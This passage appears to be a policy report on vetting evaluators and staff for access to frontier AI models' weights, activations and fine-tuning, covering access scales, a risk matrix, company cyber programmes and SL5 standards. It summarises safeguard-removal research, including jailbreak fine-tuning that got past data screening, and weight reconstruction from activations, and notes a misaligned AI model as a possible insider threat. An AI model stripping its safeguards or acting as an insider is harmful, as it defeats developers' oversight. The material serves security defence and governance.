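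| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; probabilities of each fragment of output; control over how the model chooses among them | Detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a training objective the evaluator writes; direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

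Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight or in the input would change the result. Researchers use them to train models and to search for inputs that trigger a particular behaviour.

AL1, the lowest level, already gives far more access than a customer has, because it includes the version without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use that version for help with a cyberattack. If the university researcher had bad intentions, she might get everything she needed at AL1, without access to activations.

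The list does not include a copy of the weights at the top level, AL3. Hurel and colleagues use the same scale but describe AL3 as including full access to the weights. They also place the model's unedited reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1.

Requiring the same background check for everyone at AL3 would treat a researcher who reads activations through a monitored interface like one who receives a file containing the whole model.

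Companies can also mix the levels. Charnock and colleagues say that a company worried about its trade secrets could give evaluators deeper access to a model and disclose less about how it was built. The evaluators could then read activations without seeing the training data.

### How RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues developed the Access–Risk Matrix through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants included AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some from frontier laboratories. They commented on drafts between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in January and February 2026.

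The matrix covers access by evaluation companies and independent researchers to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It does not cover access by government regulators or company employees.

Each row of the matrix is a kind of access and each column is a security risk. A rating of High means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but is not the main mechanism. Low means its contribution is indirect or limited.

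The table gives the ratings for the three rows that matter most here.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Altering its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
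| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that altering a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall and querying is among the least risky. They still rate querying High for the risk of bypassing safeguards, because people mostly do this through prompts.

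A High rating reflects how much the access contributes to an attack, not how severe the attack would be. Querying would be rated High for a model that could help design a weapon and also for one with very limited abilities. A laboratory using the matrix for vetting would have to add its own estimate of the harm.

The ratings are also expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues drew on the workshops, academic research and reported incidents, but call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Each cell has a single rating, with no range to show how much the experts disagreed.

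Background checks would do little about some of the risks in the table. Someone who steals a vetted researcher's login details gets the same access without being vetted. In August 2025, according to a Google report cited by Hurel and colleagues, attackers stole digital keys from a chatbot company and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Stronger logins and access that expires automatically protect against this kind of theft.

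The Medium rating for theft through queries refers mainly to distillation, or training one model to imitate another's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers now obscure their models' reasoning, which makes imitation harder. An evaluator who sees the full reasoning has better material for distillation than a customer does.

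Two rows of the matrix combine kinds of access that a vetting policy needs to separate. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, but it is rated High for theft largely because someone could copy the weights. "Altering internals" covers both editing the weights directly and fine-tuning through a company's service.

The effects of tampering depend on which copy of the model someone alters. An insider who hid a backdoor in the copy a company was about to release could affect every user, while a researcher who fine-tunes her own copy on the company's servers changes only the answers she gets.

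### Weights: a copy that nobody can recall

A person who holds a model's weights can copy the whole model like any other file. The developer can end the person's contract and close their account, but neither step removes the copies. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. An honest evaluator would comply, but the developer cannot reliably confirm that every copy is gone.

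The developer can also no longer see what the person does. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to develop and sell ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Anthropic could discover this because the criminal was using a service it ran. If the criminal had run a stolen copy on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no records to examine.

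Safeguards offer little protection once someone has a copy of the weights. A company's input and output filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply when the model is run elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the holder can remove it with more training.

Researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive tampering, including models that lose their abilities if someone retrains them for harmful purposes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested such defences and found that simple methods could bypass them without any retraining, because the dangerous knowledge was still in the model. The paper also proposes a training method that made attacks less successful, both with and without retraining. This suggests that defences can make attacks harder, but not that they can make a leak safe.

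Attackers usually retrain a model to remove its refusals, and rarely to teach it new dangerous skills. The harm someone can do with stolen weights therefore depends heavily on what the model learned in the developer's own training.

Someone who steals a model's weights would still need hardware powerful enough to run it, but would not need to repeat the research that produced it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with stealing know-how, such as a better training method. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but stolen know-how helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The report adds that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model.

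These problems come from having a copy of the weights. They largely disappear if the researcher instead works through the company's interface or in a secure room on its premises.

### Activations: insight, and some risk of reconstruction

A researcher can save the activations she reads unless the company blocks exports, but she cannot prompt them as she would a model. The company can end her access at any time, though it cannot take back what she has recorded or learned.

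The main security concern is that someone could use activations to work out the weights. A network with *L* layers computes:

*f*(*x*) = *f*ₗ(… *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)) …)

Someone who can see a model's activations knows each layer's input and output, so they can work on each layer separately. If they see only the final output, they have to work out all the layers together, and many different combinations of layers might produce similar outputs.

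*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) tested this on very small networks. Using activations, the researchers reconstructed a network with two hidden layers of four units each almost exactly, from far fewer test inputs than they needed with outputs alone. Two similar experiments, including one on small stacks of the attention blocks that language models use, supported the same conclusion. These results show that the risk is real in principle, but not that anyone could copy a frontier model, with its billions of weights, this way.

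*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's behavior from recovering its weights, two goals that discussions of model theft often confuse. A copy can match a model's answers on a test without having the same weights, and someone can recover many weights fairly accurately without getting a useful model. The researchers describe their results as "assisted extraction" because several stages of their recovery method relied on activations, gradients and some of the true weights. Even with this much inside information, getting from activations to a working copy is not simple.

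Charnock and colleagues list reconstruction of the model among the main risks of AL3, citing research from 2018 to 2024 in which others recovered parts of models. Some leakage begins at AL2, because token probabilities can reveal a model's size and aspects of its design. The company can limit the risk by controlling how much a researcher sees. Reading activations from a few layers for a few hundred prompts reveals much less than recording every layer in bulk, and bulk recording is easier to notice.

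Activations can also help someone get past the model's safeguards, a risk that Hurel and colleagues rate Medium for access that allows reading internals. A researcher might use what she learns from the internals to find a prompt that works on the public version, where she needs no special access. The developer could fix that weakness once it knew about it, but it could do nothing about a leaked copy of the weights.

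A third concern is that a researcher who studies a model's internals may learn something about how the company builds its models, and she could carry this know-how in her head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some know-how is worth more to a rival than any single model, because it can improve successive generations of models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

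Most of that know-how is in code, documents and conversations, and activations would reveal only some of it. The 20 experts consulted for the RAND report thought attackers of every strength could readily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely. Vetting is poor at detecting such carelessness.

### Fine-tuning through a company's service

When a company runs the fine-tuning itself, the altered model stays on its servers. The researcher can keep her training examples and her notes on what worked, but not the model. The company has her training data, can log every question she asks, and can delete the altered model when the project ends.

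A company that can see the fine-tuning data may still miss a problem. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning services to remove the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each job took 1.5 to 4 hours and cost about $50 on average. Some of the services screened training data for harmful material, but the researchers got past these checks.

The altered models mostly kept their abilities. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on a general knowledge exam scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Developers have since replaced most of these models and may have improved their screening, so the figures are a guide to how cheap the attack was in 2025. In several cases, however, the newer models in the study were more vulnerable than the older ones.

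Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing a model that customers can fine-tune amounts to releasing an "evil twin" that is just as capable and will help with anything. This is a fair warning about what the model might answer, but it overstates the similarity to releasing the weights, because the company can still monitor the fine-tuned model and delete it.

The two 2026 schemes seem to conflict on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues put it in their riskiest row. This is partly because that row also covers direct changes to the weights and safety controls. Charnock and colleagues also assume that the company adds safeguards, such as an interface that keeps the weights on its servers and a nondisclosure agreement.

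The added risk also depends on what the person could do before. An anonymous customer who fine-tunes away a model's refusals gains something the company meant to withhold. An evaluator at AL1 already has a version without refusals, so she gains almost nothing by removing them. She could still use fine-tuning to teach the model a skill it lacked, if she had suitable data.

Fine-tuning may call for less additional vetting than its position on the scale suggests, provided the company has already vetted the evaluator for the unrestricted version. The company knows much less about its customers, so with them it has to rely more on screening the fine-tuning data and testing the altered model.

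This screening is harder at AL3 because an evaluator who writes her own training objective can shape the model through the objective as well as the examples. A company that checked only the examples might miss the training's purpose.

### How the model changes the risk

Full access to a model adds little risk if the model is weak or if anyone can already download one as good. In 2023, someone launched WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, and claimed to have built it by fine-tuning a freely available model. That person would have gained nothing by stealing a closed model that was no better.

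Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and later released a version, Muse Spark Open, for anyone to download. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* notes that Meta cannot recall the released weights. After the release, vetting people who asked for those weights would have served no purpose, although Meta might still want to vet people who could see its unreleased training data or methods.

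The gap between a closed model and the best open models indicates how much a thief would gain by stealing the closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives the most recent estimate, counting how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

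Other estimates are longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its index of general ability to estimate an average lag of four months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking and computer security skills. The highest-scoring open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

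Public test scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Raschka's scores, his three-month gap would be about six months. The post also mentions that testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the original, which would make the gap look larger.

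The gap could also grow. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers, who release many of the leading open models, might fall up to nine months behind because of limited access to advanced chips and tighter defences against distillation. That figure is a projection, and recent estimates range from about three to seven months.

A thief's advantage lasts only until open models catch up. A rough estimate of the extra harm from stolen weights is therefore:

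*H* ≈ *h* × (*G* − *a*)

Here *h* is the extra harm per month that someone could do with the stolen model compared with the best open one, *G* is the gap in months, and *a* is the number of months from the model's release to its theft. Once *a* reaches *G*, the extra harm is roughly zero.

Suppose the gap is six months. Weights stolen five months after release would give the thief an advantage for about one month. If an outside evaluator leaked the same weights a month before release, *a* would be minus one and the advantage would last seven months. So the evaluators who need access most urgently, those testing a model before release, would be handling the model when a leak would do the most damage.

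The formula is too simple in several ways. Some harm is permanent, so a thief who used the model to find a dangerous design in the first week would still have it after open models caught up. The gap also differs between skills, so a laboratory worried mainly about hacking should use the longer figure. An old closed model may also still contain design secrets that the company uses in its newer ones.

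The same request can carry very different risks depending on the model. If a researcher wanted to read the activations of a two-year-old model that open models have since overtaken, she could do little harm that she could not do already. The same request for an unreleased frontier model would deserve much more scrutiny. Both would be AL3 requests, and the matrix would give them the same rating.

The table answers the four questions for a closed model that is ahead of the best open ones.

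| Kind of access | Can the person copy it out? | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the developer see what the person does? | What does it add to what the public can already do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Yes, the whole model | No | No, once the copy is on another machine | Unmonitored use of the model, with safeguards the holder can remove, until open models catch up |
| Activations, through the developer's interface | Partly: recorded numbers and anything learned from them | Yes, apart from what the person has recorded or remembers | Mostly: the inputs and the amount of data read, but not later analysis | Insight into the model's design and weak points; some risk of reconstruction |
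| Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Not the altered model, but the training examples and notes | Yes, by closing the account and deleting the altered model | Mostly: training data and queries, although harmful training can pass screening | A version with weaker safeguards or new skills; little extra for someone who already has a version without refusals |

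## What AI companies check before granting access today

OpenAI and Anthropic check some outsiders before giving them access to model abilities that ordinary customers cannot use. Both run programmes for cybersecurity specialists, and OpenAI also has programmes for biologists. All of these give query access to a model that refuses less often or has specialist training. The cybersecurity terms do not mention activations, fine-tuning or copies of the weights, so joining would not give the university researcher the access she needs to read a model's internals.

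### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, Daybreak, has two tiers of approved access. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as suitable for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a software fix works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, and it includes specialist cyber models.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) compares the access tiers by how often models completed requests about advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%.

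Almost all the added risk on these requests comes with Red, mainly because the model complies with more of them rather than because it is more skilled. The general model beat the specialist on two of OpenAI's four skill tests. These figures come from OpenAI and cover models it has since replaced with stronger ones.

Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol requires Red approval. OpenAI therefore adjusts its checks to the model's abilities as well as the kind of access. It approves organisations separately for GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest specialist model.

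Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity or business verification; stated purpose |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Fewer refusals on more models; specialist cyber models | Organisations | Separate approval; central login system for staff |
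| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of software flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; description of work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised test attacks and tools for making them | Organisations, up to 75 people | Proof of security work; organisation confirms that it runs background checks |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 people | Proof of authority to test such systems; confirmed background checks; review with the US government |

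Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. US agencies take an average of 24 days to make even a preliminary determination for a high-risk post. The companies can move faster partly because they ask much less about each person.

### Individuals prove who they are

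An individual applying to Daybreak must be at least 18, have a paid account and prove their identity. This involves a government document and a "know-your-customer" check like those banks run on new customers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic's individual applicants must show an original photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

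Identity checks let OpenAI and Anthropic connect an account to a real person. This helps them enforce bans, particularly at OpenAI, where a person can verify only one account or organisation. The companies learn little about whether the person is trustworthy. Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs to verify identity, and neither company's guidance for individuals mentions checking criminal records or previous jobs.

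OpenAI also requires individual members to log in with a physical security key, a small device that makes an approved user's login harder to steal. OpenAI may withdraw Daybreak access from anyone who stops using one.

Identity verification can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to apply again. OpenAI could correct the mistake because those people had only queried a model on its servers.

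### Organisations vouch for their staff

Companies applying for Daybreak complete a form and then a "Know Your Business" check, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI also checks whether the company is eligible and suitable. If OpenAI approves the application, the company's administrators turn on access for approved staff. OpenAI's general verification guidance, *API Organization Verification*, mentions possible checks against business registers and tax records, along with risk screening.

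OpenAI's application form for trusted cybersecurity access makes the customer responsible for its staff. The form's terms, given in English in the Albanian edition, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, limit access to staff with a "valid need". This resembles the need-to-know rule for US clearances, except that the customer decides who needs access. The customer also guarantees that its answers are true, must report suspected misuse and is liable for everything its approved accounts do.

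Anthropic asks for more evidence about an organisation's work. A company with its own red team (staff who test its systems by attacking them) can show a security certificate or a reward scheme for people who report flaws. The company must also name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. A specialist testing firm can instead show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

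Only Anthropic's two upper tiers require background checks, and the organisation has to attest that it carries them out. Anthropic's programme page does not describe the checks, and an earlier October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) refers applicants to a separate article for the security requirements. The value of the attestation depends on what the organisation checks and how well.

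Suppose Daniel, the database engineer who took a series of British government jobs, joins an approved testing firm. His employer might know about his old conviction and his gambling, or it might know only his name and qualifications. Anthropic would know that the firm runs background checks and that Daniel belongs to the team named in its application. Under the published procedure, Anthropic would not learn about his debts or the foreign businessman who lent him money.

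Anthropic mainly considers whether outsiders could put pressure on Daniel's employer, whereas a government investigator considers whether a foreign state could put pressure on Daniel himself. When deciding which organisations to admit, Anthropic looks at the laws where each one operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

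An approved organisation can also pass access on to its clients, though Anthropic requires separate approval for this. A testing firm's staff may use Claude to produce a report for a client, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI normally restricts Daybreak to internal work, but approved partners can build its cyber models into their products and services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The more freely a partner's customers can direct the model, the more OpenAI relies on the partner's checks instead of its own.

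### Biology

OpenAI offers life scientists two kinds of restricted access. One gives approved organisations wider use of its general models for biology. The other gives them GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, after a limited preview (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

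Applicants for the general models describe their organisation and what they plan to do. OpenAI says this helps it separate credible users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". During the Rosalind preview, it also asked whether an organisation was doing legitimate research, according to its *Request access* form.

Academic laboratories at US universities can apply for Rosalind through a separate plan with its own verification (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of defences against biological threats (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

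Neither Meta's review of LLaMA applicants nor a check of an applicant's purpose does much to stop a scientist at a respected laboratory who intends to misuse the model. Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work does not relax its safeguards on biology, so a security specialist cannot use that approval to get help with a dangerous biology experiment.

### Partner lists and outside evaluators

Companies sometimes choose partners before they open applications. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their systems. Those organisations move into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models. This saves time, as transferring a government clearance does, but members of the top tier may have entered under different rules.

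The US government has also had a role in such lists. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for choosing them. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but objects that smaller firms and researchers cannot tell how to qualify.

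Security specialists in these programmes use the model to test computer systems, while outside evaluators test the model itself. An evaluator who joined Daybreak could learn how the model answers difficult requests, but the published terms would not entitle her to see its activations.

Laboratories set evaluators' terms case by case, and the field has no agreed meaning for "sufficient" access, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access a laboratory has given them, or how much freedom they have to test the model. That uncertainty complicates vetting, because the suitable depth of checking depends on what the person will be able to do.

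The published cybersecurity tiers offer a model for vetting people who query a less restricted system, but they do not show how well the same checks would protect the system's weights.

### Compared with the lowest government checks

The table compares the companies' published cybersecurity checks with the UK baseline check and a US Tier 1 investigation, because those two are the first steps in their governments' vetting systems.

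| What the check covers | UK baseline check | US Tier 1 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents | Fingerprints and records | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie; for organisations, business details |
| Work history | At least three years | Recent work and study | None listed for individuals; Anthropic asks testing teams for proof of skill |
| Criminal record | Unspent convictions | Federal records and any arrests | None listed at most tiers; organisations confirm background checks at Anthropic's upper two |
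| Purpose | Follows from the job | Follows from the job | Applicant describes it; Anthropic asks for proof at its upper tiers |
| Employer | Carries out the check | Federal agency requests the check | The company verifies the organisation |
| Use after approval | Left to managers | Record checks planned for low-risk staff | The company can monitor prompts and answers |

The companies' checks cover personal history in less depth than either government check. The gap with Tier 1 is smaller for some applicants because, according to RAND, people who only need to show that they are suitable for a job may just complete a questionnaire before they start work. But that questionnaire is about the applicant, while a company's form is mostly about the organisation and its project.

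AI companies learn more about an applicant's purpose than governments do. A government already knows why a new official needs a ministry's computers, because it created the job. When a stranger wants help attacking a network, OpenAI asks what the work is and who has authorised it.

A person's purpose and employer are weak evidence of good faith. Jack Teixeira and Linwei Ding both had real jobs that gave them a reason to be near the information they took. Checks on purpose and employer are easier to justify when users can only query a model, because the company can watch for misuse and close the account.

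That defence depends on monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from people in its programme so that it can detect misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption may use the models without their data being kept, which leaves Anthropic less to examine if something goes wrong.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the checks work. OpenAI does not explain the checks behind an individual decision, and its support staff cannot overrule one. Neither company's programme pages give the share of applicants refused or the number of approved users caught misusing a model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form acknowledges that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that the company also relies on other safeguards.

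### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality, but Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of all its users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its most capable class of model, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and another model, Claude Mythos 5.

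The department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, even inside the United States, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. RUSI quotes the letter as instructing Anthropic to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, including its own employees. The immediate effect is the same under both descriptions, because Anthropic could not lawfully serve those people without a licence.

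RUSI gives two reasons for the order. The department cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", and it disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic was already in a wider dispute with the government over military uses of its models, so outsiders could reasonably suspect that security was not the only motive.

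Anthropic suspended both models for all its customers. It had begun asking some consumer users for government ID in April, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, but this did not give it the nationality of everyone using the models. Some documents it accepts, such as driving licences, often do not show nationality, and verifying a business does not establish the nationality of each employee.

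The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access. Just Security describes two weeks of negotiation before that, while De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days.

With reliable records of nationality, Anthropic might have kept the models available to Americans. Keeping them available to foreign employees would also have required a government willing to accept some further check or to issue licences quickly. The order, as RUSI quotes it, did not distinguish between an unknown customer abroad and a researcher Anthropic had employed for years.

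Individual licences would have been a poor substitute for graded vetting. Under existing export rules, each application to release controlled technology to a foreign employee covers one person and includes their résumé. A company could apply for a few researchers in sensitive posts, but it could hardly do so for every foreign customer of a popular chatbot.

Anthropic's newer cybersecurity tiers would probably not prevent another shutdown of this kind. They identify organisations that have passed a check, but administrators add the staff, and the listed requirements do not include nationality. The tiers could help the company show that it had restricted a dangerous ability to known users, if the government were willing to consider that.

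The main criticism is that the order was disproportionate. Just Security argues that controls should depend on what a person could access and on their own contacts and conduct. Under US arms export rules, nationality alone already does not bar someone from access to controlled military items, and the rules allow some transfers after screening for ties to particular countries. The government therefore had a precedent for narrower controls.

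The order would also have affected a large part of the AI research field. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many will have become citizens, so the order would not have covered all of them. RUSI adds that allied countries learned they could lose an important model overnight, which gives them a reason to build or choose alternatives.

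A defender of the order could reply that the government had to act quickly if the jailbreak was serious, and that it did not choose the worldwide shutdown. Anthropic suspended everyone because it could not separate its users. This defence depends on how dangerous the flaw was and whether the government could have limited the ability in question without cutting off the whole model.

Even if the flaw was serious, restricting access by nationality was a crude way to contain it. A jailbreak works for anyone who enters the right prompt, including an American criminal or a foreign agent using a stolen American account. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who both leaked classified documents, were US citizens.

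The June settlement covered only those two models, so the department could issue a similar order against another laboratory. About a week before the letter, a presidential memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security recommends that the government use that offer to support graded checks on foreign staff instead of imposing another general ban.

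## Proposals for graded vetting at AI companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes are for outsiders, but the people with the deepest access to a model are usually the company's own staff. Since 2024 several groups have proposed vetting staff according to the damage they could do. The earliest proposal, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five security levels for companies that hold valuable weights.

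### RAND's levels and the staff inside them

Each of RAND's security levels, from SL1 to SL5, describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences should withstand, and a company at one level also needs the measures from the levels below. RAND drew up the measures after interviewing 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It covers insiders only from SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

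| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main measures concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Outsiders only | Regular security training; drills to find staff who break the rules |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat programme; a way to report security risks; approval by several people for sensitive work on the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Advanced insider threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors |
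| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

RAND's security levels rate a company's defences as a whole, not individual posts. RAND focused more on how many people can access the model weights. At SL3, a company reduces that number and requires the remaining people to use software that makes copying harder. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

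In a 2024 report, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security as one of five areas of work. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025, aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, companies on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

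RAND dealt only with someone stealing, copying or imitating the weights. The later task force also wants to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage. It counts a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, although its first draft contains no measures specific to that danger.

### The SL5 Standard's five grades of staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the task force's first draft. It supplements a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The named contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but they do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

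The rules protect "covered models", meaning those a company decides are capable enough to need SL5 protection. The company assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close its holder comes to covered models and critical security systems, and reviews the levels each year.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the holder agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Private SF-86 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledges monitoring |
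| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Increases with level | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, interviews with the person and referees | Increases with level | Also gives notice of travel; acknowledges two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | As SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also follows special custodian rules; restrictions after leaving |

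The "Private SF-86" is a disclosure form modelled on the US clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. If a new employee needs access before the checks finish, the company must add other, temporary safeguards. This arrangement resembles the US preliminary determination.

One objection to the lowest level is that a receptionist at an SL5 company might have to disclose more than one at a federal agency, because the US government gives applicants for low-risk posts a shorter form, the SF 85. A defender could reply that the draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, who might well start with a junior employee's building pass. That reply is weaker for staff who work nowhere near a covered model. A company could test it by finding out what the long form reveals about those staff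 that a baseline check would miss.

The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. British departments formally review clearances far less often. The company also rescreens people when they move to a higher-level post or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. A company with 300 people would rescreen about 277 a year if all were at SenL-5 and 200 if all were at SenL-1. The levels therefore differ only a little in rescreening and mostly in interviews, monitoring and restrictions on life outside work.

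Frequent rescreening may partly make up for a company's lack of access to Rap Back's arrest notices. But thirteen months between screenings is still a long time if someone has begun to steal, since Snowden's mass downloads took less than a year.

Thiergart and colleagues also require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on a covered model or the encryption keys that protect it. If the operation concerns the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

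### One protected area for every kind of deep access

The draft places covered models in Weight Enclaves, groups of machines that the company isolates from the rest of its secure network. Any system that needs direct access to the weights runs there, whether for training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to answer queries) or interpretability research, including reading activations. Staff cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They must test each program and have it cryptographically signed before it can run.

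A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if every other safeguard fails. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a rate. At a hypothetical one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to leave the enclave. The same limit would slow anyone who tried to record activations in bulk.

The draft also requires every machine on the secure network, and every place from which staff use it, to be inside a Red Zone, a radio-shielded space built to standards the US government uses for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people at SenL-5 may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including a SenL-4 employee who has passed the same interviews, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

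This leaves little room to vet people differently according to the kind of access they need. The university researcher reading a covered model's activations, a colleague fine-tuning it and a third person only querying it on the secure network would all have to work inside a Red Zone, so each would need either SenL-5 or an escort. The five levels still determine what the company knows about a person and what it monitors, but they divide people into only two groups for entry.

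A company could draw finer distinctions by giving people in the same room different permissions. A researcher might submit a signed program that reads activations from two layers, while only a custodian and a second approver could move a file of weights. The researcher could then work at a lower vetting level under escort.

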